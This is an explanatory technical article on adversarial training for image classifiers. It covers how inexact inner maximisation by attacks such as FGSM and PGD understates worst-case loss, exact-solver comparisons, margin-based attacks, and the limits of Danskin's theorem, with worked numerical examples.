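# Inexact inner maximisation in adversarial training, and why stronger attacks defeat models trained against weaker ones

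## Adversarial training and the search inside it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within permitted limits so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the neural network then gives the wrong class, often with high confidence. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces such attacks to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, with Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio as first authors, independently showed how to compute adversarial examples for neural networks by following gradients.

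NIST judges adversarial training to be one of the few defences that have proved resilient. As the model learns, the trainer repeatedly attacks it and fits it to the attacked inputs with their correct labels. Each attack searches for the change to an input that most increases the model's loss. For a neural network, there is rarely any guarantee that the search has found the worst change, and this causes most of the method's problems.

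### The objective and one step of training

The trainer first fixes a perturbation set S, meaning the changes open to the attacker. For images the usual choice lets every pixel shift by at most ε, which makes S a box centred on the image. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x with correct label y; the common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as

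$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation: for one input and fixed weights, find the permitted change δ with the highest loss. The average of these maxima is the robust loss.

The order of the two operations matters. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes the attacker as moving second, tailoring δ to the exact weights the trainer has committed to. A model that does well on this objective is therefore robust even to an attacker who knows everything about it.

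One step of training, on a batch of perhaps a hundred images, goes like this:

1. Hold the weights fixed and attack every image in the batch, which gives each image x its own perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed inputs x + δ, keeping the original labels.
3. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient, throw the perturbations away and go on to the next batch.

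Step 2 treats δ as a constant, which Danskin's theorem justifies when δ is the true maximiser. Step 1 takes most of the computing time, because an attack of seven gradient steps requires seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights. Solving the inner problem exactly would take far longer. It would mean solving an integer program with as many variables as the network has hidden units, for every training example on every pass through the data. The tutorial rules this out as impractical.

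Adversarial training can greatly reduce errors under attack even when the search is approximate. The tutorial demonstrates this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, a network misclassified 1.1% of the test images, but it misclassified 71% when a 20-step attack shifted the pixels by up to a tenth of their range. A second network of the same design, trained on attacked images, misclassified 2.8% under the same attack.

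### One step of search: FGSM

The cheapest attack in common use takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate, so it moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

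For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is exactly the worst permitted change. With weights w = (2, −1) and an input x = (0.5, 0.2) labelled +1, the margin is w·x = 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is positive, so the classifier is right. Each coordinate can shift by up to ε = 0.3, and a change δ alters the margin by 2δ₁ − δ₂. The two terms do not interact, so the attacker can minimise each separately. Setting δ₁ = −0.3 lowers the margin by 0.6, and δ₂ = +0.3 lowers it by another 0.3. The total reduction, 0.9, is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The input is now (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1 and the classifier is wrong. FGSM finds the same point. With logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the gradient at x is about (−0.62, 0.31), so FGSM steps in the direction (−, +) and raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.74.

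The same sum explains why models with large inputs are so fragile. With n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, the attacker can reduce the margin by εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when FGSM shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range.

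They also trained deeper networks on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-perturbed images, an early form of adversarial training. This reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. The effects of random changes on the loss mostly cancel out, so training has to include a search for changes that increase it.

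FGSM is no longer exact in a deep network. The argument for linear models relied on the gradient having the same signs everywhere in the box, but a deep network's loss is curved, so the signs at the original image may not hold a short distance away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that FGSM solves a linearised problem, in which the loss is replaced by its tangent at x. The maximum over the box is then L(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. How close this is to the true maximum depends on how close to linear the loss is across the box.

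One bend is enough to break it. Give the classifier above a constant of 0.2 and a single hidden unit that stays silent until x₁ exceeds 0.7, so that the margin becomes

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 − 20·max(0, x₁ − 0.7).

At x = (0.5, 0.2) the hidden unit is inactive, the margin is 1.0, and the slopes are the same as in the linear case. FGSM therefore moves to (0.2, 0.5) again, where the margin is 0.1 and the model still classifies the input correctly. But at (0.8, 0.5), which is also inside the box, the hidden unit is active and the margin is −0.7. This point is an adversarial example, but the slopes at the original input point away from it.

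### Many steps of search: PGD and restarts

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and looks at the slopes again after each:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π_S returns the perturbation to the permitted set whenever a step has left it. For the pixel box, Π_S clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss. For limits other than a box, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the general rule that each step follows the direction of unit length, under the chosen measure of distance, that increases the loss fastest. FGSM is a single PGD step from the original image with α = ε.

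In the example with the hidden unit, taking small steps is not enough to find the failure. Starting from the original input, PGD follows the same slopes to the same harmless corner and stays there. If x₁ instead starts above 0.7, the hidden unit is already on and the slope is reversed, so PGD reaches the corner where the classifier fails. A uniformly random start in the box has a one in six chance of landing in this region. Attackers therefore use restarts, which means they run the attack again from other random points and keep the worst result for the classifier. Ten random starts would all miss the failure about 16% of the time, and twenty would miss it about 3% of the time.

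Mądry and colleagues trained with one random start per image. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8, on pixels that run from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at one edge of its interval has to travel 0.6 on MNIST to reach the other edge, but the steps add up to only 0.4. On CIFAR-10 it has to travel 16, and the steps add up to 14. A single run therefore cannot reach every corner of the box from every start. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, because each image gets a new random start whenever it comes round again. Skipping restarts is a sensible way to save computation, though by then the weights have changed and the new start is on a different loss surface.

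### Attacks by what they use

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only labels. NIST notes that recent black-box methods often succeed with fewer than a thousand queries per input.

Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used one called SPSA. It draws random vectors with entries of +1 or −1, measures the loss a short distance forwards and backwards along each, averages the differences to estimate the gradient, and then steps and projects much as PGD does. SPSA suits a black-box attacker, but Uesato and colleagues used it on models whose weights they had. A true gradient describes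 the loss in an infinitely small neighbourhood, where the loss can be jagged or flat even if it rises steeply a little further out. SPSA measures changes over finite distances, so it can detect that rise.

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on one model and applies it to another. Its success depends on how similar the two models are, so a failed attack is hard to interpret. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack, even though its true accuracy on worst-case inputs was 0%.

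Whether an attack is adaptive depends on how it was designed, and it may use any of these techniques. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of that defence and is restricted only by the agreed limits on the perturbation. If the defenders then change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive.

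### Why every attack gives only a bound

All these methods return some δ inside S, so the loss they reach is a lower bound on the maximum loss over S. Robust accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a perfect attacker would make the model misclassify every input that the attack does, and possibly others. In the linear example, an attack that moves only the first coordinate reduces the margin to 0.2, so the input is counted as safe, but the full attack reduces the margin to −0.1 and the model misclassifies the input.

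The loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, and more test images make it more precise. Uesato and colleagues point out that the loss under an attack instead underestimates the true robust loss, and more images do not remove this bias. They call the difference between the true robust loss and the loss under a particular attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

Stronger attacks tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy, and so does combining attacks if the evaluator takes the worst result for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half of the test images, and the halves do not overlap. The model's accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% under both, which is why *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends scoring the best attack per image. A lower bound requires a proof. Zhao contrasts attacks with certificates,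 which prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer, including changes that a search would miss. Certificates are often conservative and can fail on inputs that are safe.

Adversarial training with an attack minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and this bound can fall while the true loss stays the same. Minimising an upper bound would guarantee that the true loss lies below it. The training loss can fall because training has removed adversarial examples or because it has made them harder for that attack to find, and it is impossible to tell which from the loss alone. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that if the training attack does not reliably find adversarial examples, the model will not resist stronger attacks.

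### The case that PGD is enough

How much this matters depends on how far PGD usually stops below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that, for practical purposes, it stops close to the maximum. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box around each image, and ran every start until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

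The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the box and in directions nearly at right angles to one another. Yet for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. If nearly all local maxima are about equally high, it hardly matters which one the search finds. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would find significantly better maxima than PGD, so they called PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order methods, which use gradients but no higher derivatives. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if it withstands every attacker with realistic computing power.

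They noted that the experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values. Finding no outlier in 100,000 starts makes it unlikely that more than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to a much higher maximum for that image. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If PGD reaches such a maximum only when twenty particular numbers start in the correct half of their intervals, about one start in a million qualifies, and the experiment would most likely have missed it. Whether or not such maxima are common, random starts sample a space this large only sparsely.

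The clustering could mean that every run found a near-optimal point, but it could also mean that the gradients misdirected every run in the same way, since all 100,000 runs climbed the same loss with the same gradients. The experiment measures how much PGD's result varies with its starting point, so it provides little evidence about a fault common to all the runs. Only an attack built differently can test for such a fault. Even within PGD, using more steps than in training can produce stronger attacks. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD kept 50.0% accuracy under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

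## How far practical attacks fall short of the worst perturbation

An attack can miss the worst perturbation in two ways. Its search may stop at a local maximum well below the global one, or it may maximise the wrong quantity, since a perturbation can raise the cross-entropy a lot without changing the model's answer. More steps and restarts help only with the first problem. On small networks, researchers have measured the shortfall by comparing attacks with solvers that find the exact worst case.

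### Why exact search is hard

Most of these networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, as their hidden units. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z), so it is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. The hidden unit in the earlier two-pixel example is a ReLU.

Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function of its input. Finding the worst perturbation is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

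Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Asking whether an adversarial example exists inside a box is a question of this form. There is probably no fast method for every case, because it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

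The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes a ReLU. For this clause the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r))),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all are false. The network then adds up the clauses. Its output equals the number of clauses only if the input solves the puzzle. (A few extra ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1.) Anyone who could always find the worst input in a box could therefore solve any such puzzle.

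This result concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct. Trained networks may be much easier, so how far PGD falls short on them has to be measured.

### How exact solvers work

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, avoids trying every pattern. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from what its input implies, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repairs are not enough. They tested it on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. At one input point, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 altered the network's advice. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours.

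Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handed the problem to a commercial optimiser instead, and were 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. They first compute bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the input to each ReLU, given the permitted perturbations. If u is at most 0, the ReLU is always off, and if l is at least 0, it is always on. In both cases it is linear and causes no difficulty. Otherwise it is unstable, and they describe its output y with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

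y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

The four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0.

In the two-pixel example, x₁ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 within the box, so the hidden unit's input z = x₁ − 0.7 lies between −0.5 and 0.1. The margin is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 − 20y. With a = 0, the lowest margin is 0.1, at the corner (0.2, 0.5) where FGSM stopped. With a = 1, the lowest margin is −0.7, at (0.8, 0.5). The solver has found the adversarial example that FGSM missed and proved that no point in the box has a lower margin.

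With many unstable ReLUs, the solver cannot try every combination. It first lets each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is at least as bad as the true worst case. It then fixes the variables one by one and drops a branch once this bound shows that the branch contains no perturbation more damaging than the worst found so far.

The solver's running time depends mostly on the number of unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. In the one trained against PGD, an average of 546 ReLUs were unstable per image, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. The other was trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss, computed by convex relaxation. It averaged 121 unstable ReLUs, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image.

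### Measured gaps

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to check the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. The attack minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty that vanishes once the target class has the highest logit (the raw score a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities). It does not use cross-entropy, so any failure to find the smallest perturbation is a failure of the search.

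The MNIST network tested had fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images, the attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes, and Reluplex then searched for a closer adversarial example until it had located the minimum distortion, measured as the largest change to any pixel, to within 0.001. On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches in time. The minimum distortion averaged 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the attack. On a version trained against PGD, Reluplex finished 81 searches, and the averages were 0.193 and 0.211. The exact search improved on the attack by an average of about 12% for both networks.

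The attack fell much further short in some cases. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact results were 21% to 47% better than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. Taking random steps first did not help much. A small step towards the known nearest example was enough for gradient descent to reach it, but an attacker without an exact solver does not know which way to step.

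Carlini and colleagues took the average error of 12% in distance as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that first-order attacks are close to universal. They also found that adversarial training had really worked. Among the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165, although it fell in seven. Still, a 12% error in distance can make an evaluation at a fixed ε wrong. If the nearest adversarial example is at 0.19 and the attack finds one at 0.21, an evaluation at ε = 0.2 counts the image as safe.

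Tjeng and colleagues measured how often this happens across the whole MNIST test set. Their PGD-trained network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, had an error of 9.03% under PGD at ε = 0.1. The exact figure was 9.74%. They also obtained exact figures for four networks of one design, each trained by convex relaxation for a different ε:

| ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
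|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. It excludes images that the network misclassifies without any attack, since PGD did not cause those errors. At ε = 0.4, PGD failed on over two-fifths of the remaining images for which an adversarial example existed. None of these four networks had trained against PGD, so none had learned to make it miss adversarial examples.

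Part of this gap comes from how Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked another MNIST network trained by convex relaxation for ε = 0.4, with five random starts per image. Accuracy under PGD was 54.96%, compared with an exact value of 52.40%. They then corrected for two faults in the gradients. One arises when the loss is almost zero, and the other when a perturbation switches some ReLUs on or off, so that the gradient at the starting point describes the wrong set of active units. These corrections lowered accuracy under attack to 54.09%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that careful use of PGD removes much of the ten-point gap and leaves one or two points unexplained.

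### Why the gap can grow with ε

When the smallest successful perturbation is far below ε, adversarial examples usually fill a large part of the box, and many of PGD's random starting points lead to them. They may occupy only a small region at the edge if the smallest one is close to ε.

A modified version of the two-pixel example shows this. In the original, the hidden unit switches on at x₁ = 0.7, and the smallest shift that fools the classifier is 0.263. If the unit instead switches on at x₁ = 0.78, with a slope five times as steep, the worst corner still has a margin of −0.7, but the smallest successful shift rises to 0.293, just inside the limit of 0.3. PGD then finds the corner from one in thirty starting points instead of one in six, and the chance that ten random starts all miss it rises from 16% to about 71%.

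Tjeng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their four networks. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell steeply as the minimum distortion approached ε. For the same minimum distortion, it also did worse on the networks trained for larger ε. The loss can curve more across a larger box, so the slopes at a random starting point are less useful for predicting the loss at the far corners. Tjeng and colleagues concluded that a network could look robust to PGD simply because training had pushed most of its adversarial examples to just inside the limit.

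The gap does not always grow with ε. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested a smaller MNIST network, also trained by convex relaxation. PGD understated the error by 1.1 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 2.5 at 0.2, 2.6 at 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.4. At 0.4 the network misclassified 68% of images without any attack, so there were few left for PGD to miss.

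### What small networks can show

For the network and images tested, an exact measurement of the worst perturbation can prove that PGD misses adversarial examples, and that adversarial training increased robustness to every permitted attack, including attacks not yet invented. It cannot give the size of the gap between PGD and the worst perturbation for the much larger networks that people use in practice.

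The published gaps may also be too small. Unstable ReLUs slow down exact solvers, and they also make the loss bend inside the box, which makes gradients misleading. The networks that solvers can finish are therefore likely to be the ones on which PGD works best. Salman and colleagues gave the solver an hour per image on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained against PGD at ε = 0.1. The error under PGD was 15.86%, but they could only establish that the true error was between 16.25% and 34.37%. Most of that range may come from images that are safe but hard to verify, but it is too wide to support a claim that PGD is nearly exact on this network.

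Results on colour photographs have a different weakness. Tjeng and colleagues analysed a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained by convex relaxation for ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. PGD raised the error to 76.52%, and the true worst-case error was between 77.29% and 77.60%. The gap is small, but the network already misclassified 72.93% of the images without an attack.

Solvers have improved, but PGD can still fall well short of the worst perturbation. *E-Globe* (2026), which introduces a faster verification method, again compares PGD with an exact solver on MNIST. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per search, but its estimates of the worst case were very loose, often missing the exact optimum by more than 0.2. A slower search based on nonlinear optimisation kept the gap below 0.05. The gap matters more for training, which fits the model to whatever perturbation the attack returns, than for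 measuring accuracy, where it makes no difference once the attack has changed the model's answer.

### When a higher loss leaves the answer unchanged

Even a perfect search can fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. An attacker wants to maximise the classification error, which is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. This error changes only at the boundary between classes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. Attacks such as PGD therefore maximise a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy.

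Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives an example with four classes, of which "dog" is correct and comes first. Suppose that the attacker can reach two perturbations, with these probabilities:

- (0.49, 0.51, 0, 0), where the model answers "cat" and the cross-entropy is −log 0.49 = 0.71;
- (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25), where the model still answers "dog" and the cross-entropy is −log 0.26 = 1.35.

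An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that leaves the model's answer right, even when another perturbation would make it wrong. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the model's answer depends on which class has the highest probability. With two classes, raising the loss far enough always causes an error, because the model is wrong exactly when the probability of the correct class falls below one half. With K classes, the correct class can still have the highest probability when that probability is barely above 1/K. For a thousand classes, the loss can therefore approach 6.9 without an error, although an error is possible at about 0.69.

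Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to using the same loss to train the model and to find the perturbation. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half whenever the model is wrong. Lowering this bound during training therefore limits the error, but raising it during an attack does not necessarily increase the error.

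They also work out a case in which the search is exact. A linear classifier has two inputs and three classes, with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the point (0, −1) the scores are (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct. The attacker may move the point by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy in this disc is highest at (0, −0.2), where the probabilities are about (0.38, 0.31, 0.31) and the classifier is still right. If the attacker moves diagonally, to about (0.57, −0.43), the probabilities become (0.40, 0.15, 0.45) and the classifier is wrong, even though the cross-entropy is lower. More restarts would not help, because the attack has already found the global maximum of its objective. The mismatch also depends on the perturbation set. If each coordinate could move by 0.8 independently, the attacker could change both by the full amount, and maximising cross-entropy would find an error.

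Cross-entropy loss can also become too small to guide an attack reliably. If the correct class leads by 20 in the logits, the loss is about two billionths, and rounding errors can swamp its gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan found this in ordinary networks not designed to resist attacks. One CIFAR-10 network kept 6.26% accuracy under PGD at ε = 4. When they re-attacked the surviving images with a loss aimed at the second most likely class, accuracy fell to 0.10%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 65.58% to 64.82% when they corrected for both small losses and switching ReLUs.

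### Attacking the margin

Robey and colleagues replace the attacker's objective with one that matches the error. For each wrong class j, they define the negative margin as the logit of class j minus the logit of the correct class. The model is wrong as soon as one of these differences is positive. The attacker therefore solves

$$\max_{j\neq y}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\big[f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)\big],$$

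where f_j is the logit of class j and y is the correct class. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists in S. In the three-class example, this objective leads straight to the diagonal move.

The new objective removes the mismatch, but the guarantee holds only if the attacker finds the true maximum. For a deep network, each of these searches is as hard as before and can still stop at a local maximum.

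BETA ("best targeted attack") runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the method, starts each search from a random point in the permitted set. On nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. AutoAttack is a much slower ensemble of four attacks. An existing attack that also targets specific wrong classes did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps, so BETA's main contribution is an explanation of why such attacks work.

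In training, Robey and colleagues gave the attacker and the trainer different objectives. BETA chooses the perturbation by its margin, and the trainer then minimises cross-entropy at the perturbed input. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker's gain is no longer exactly the trainer's loss. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and tested each against FGSM, PGD with two different numbers of steps, BETA, and a version of PGD with automatic step sizes. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these five attacks, for the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and for the end of training.

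| Training attack | Accuracy without attack (best checkpoint) | Lowest accuracy under attack (best checkpoint) | Lowest accuracy under attack (end of training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA's benefit is small at the best checkpoint. MART, a variant of PGD training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples, reached 44.8% with ten steps, more than BETA did with the same number. The difference is much larger at the end of training, because accuracy under attack on new images hardly fell with BETA. In PGD training, this accuracy peaks and then falls as training continues, a problem called robust overfitting.

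Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from the mismatched loss. Their experiment suggests this, but it changed the loss and also made the search much more thorough. On CIFAR-10, BETA runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, while PGD runs one. A comparison with PGD training that used nine restarts per image would help separate the two explanations. BETA training also takes considerably more computation because of the extra searches, and the amount grows with the number of classes.

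## What a missed maximum does to the training update

A missed maximum makes a model look more robust than it is. During training, it also affects the weights, because the update uses the gradient at the perturbation the attack found. That gradient can differ from the gradient of the robust loss, and can even point the opposite way.

### Danskin's theorem

For one image x with label y, the worst-case loss is a function of the weights alone:

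$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Differentiating φ looks difficult, because the worst δ itself moves when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, removes the difficulty. It requires S to be closed and bounded, and it requires the gradient of L with respect to the weights to exist and to vary continuously with both θ and δ. Then, as the weights start to move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

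$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where S*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation δ* attains it, φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y). The trainer can find δ*, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual.

The linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1), input (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.3 shows this at work. Its lowest margin within the box is

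0.5w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 0.3|w₁| − 0.3|w₂|,

and the gradient of this expression at (2, −1) is (0.5 − 0.3, 0.2 + 0.3) = (0.2, 0.5). Holding the worst perturbation fixed gives the same answer, because the margin at the perturbed input (0.2, 0.5) is 0.2w₁ + 0.5w₂.

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify adversarial training, but acknowledged that neural networks break its conditions. The gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off, though they expected training never to land exactly on such a point. The larger problem is that PGD finds local maxima. They dealt with this by shrinking S to a subset S′ in which the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem then applies to S′, so the update reduces the loss against an attacker who stays inside S′, but real attackers have no reason to do so. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts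 that the theorem does not strictly apply to an approximate search, and justifies PGD training by its results in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### A step that raises the true loss

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and the attacker has two perturbations. Perturbation A gives a loss of 1 + θ, and perturbation B gives 2 − θ. At θ = 0 the losses are 1 and 2, but the attack finds only A. The gradient at A is 1, so a step of 0.1 moves θ to −0.1. The observed loss falls from 1 to 0.9, while the true robust loss rises from 2 to 2.1.

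An attack that found B would have moved θ to 0.1 and lowered the true loss to 1.9. The best weight is θ = 0.5, where both perturbations give a loss of 1.5. If the attack keeps returning A, training moves θ away from 0.5. After ten steps θ is −1, the observed loss is 0 and the true loss is 3. In terms of Mądry and colleagues' argument, S′ contains only A, and training has eliminated the loss on S′.

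A smaller learning rate only slows the damage, and getting close to the maximum doesn't help much either. If A gave a loss of 1.99 + θ, the attack's loss would be within 0.5% of the true maximum at θ = 0, but the same step would still raise the true loss to 2.1.

The outcome depends on how the two gradients are aligned. For a small learning rate η, an update computed at A changes the loss at B by about

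−η ∇_θL_A · ∇_θL_B.

The loss at B rises if the weight gradients at A and B point in broadly opposite directions, and falls if they broadly agree. Had B's loss been 2 + θ, fitting the model to A would have lowered both losses. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce real robustness, as long as the perturbations it finds exploit the same weaknesses as the ones it misses. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's final losses cluster tightly, but this does not establish whether the weaknesses are the same, because it concerns the loss values at the maxima and not the weight gradients there.

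When the attack misses the maximum, the training update can also barely correct the fault. In the two-pixel example with a hidden unit, the margin was 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 − 20·max(0, x₁ − 0.7). PGD from the original input stops at (0.2, 0.5), where the unit is off, so the gradients for the unit's threshold (0.7) and coefficient (−20) are both zero. With a very small learning rate η, an update that raises the margin at this point raises it by only about 1.4η at the failing corner, (0.8, 0.5), through the weights that act on both points. An update computed at the failing corner would raise the margin there by about 402η, almost entirely by moving the threshold.

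### When several perturbations tie

Even an exact search may not give a good update. Danskin's formula takes a maximum over all the worst perturbations, but Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from it that uses only one. It states that if the weight gradient at any maximiser is nonzero, φ falls in the direction of its negative. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this corollary is false.

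Cevher, one of the co-authors, teaches with a short counterexample in which a gradient step raises the worst-case loss even though the attack is exact. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero and is therefore a maximiser, so an exact attack may return δ = 1. The gradient in θ is then 1, and a descent step of any size raises the worst-case loss. A step of 0.1, for example, moves θ to −0.1 and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1.

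The proof contains a sign error. Mądry and colleagues computed the rate of change of φ in the direction of the gradient, found it positive, and concluded that φ must fall in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for a differentiable function. But a maximum over several tied perturbations can have a kink, where it rises in both directions, as |θ| does at zero.

In this example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no update could have helped. With two weights, a tie can spoil the update even when a better direction exists. Let the weights be a and b, and let two perturbations give losses of

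1 + 2a + b  and  1 − a + b.

At a = b = 0, both perturbations give a loss of 1, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, descending the first gradient changes the losses to 0.5 and 1.1, and descending the second changes them to 1.1 and 0.8. Either step raises the worst-case loss to 1.1, although lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

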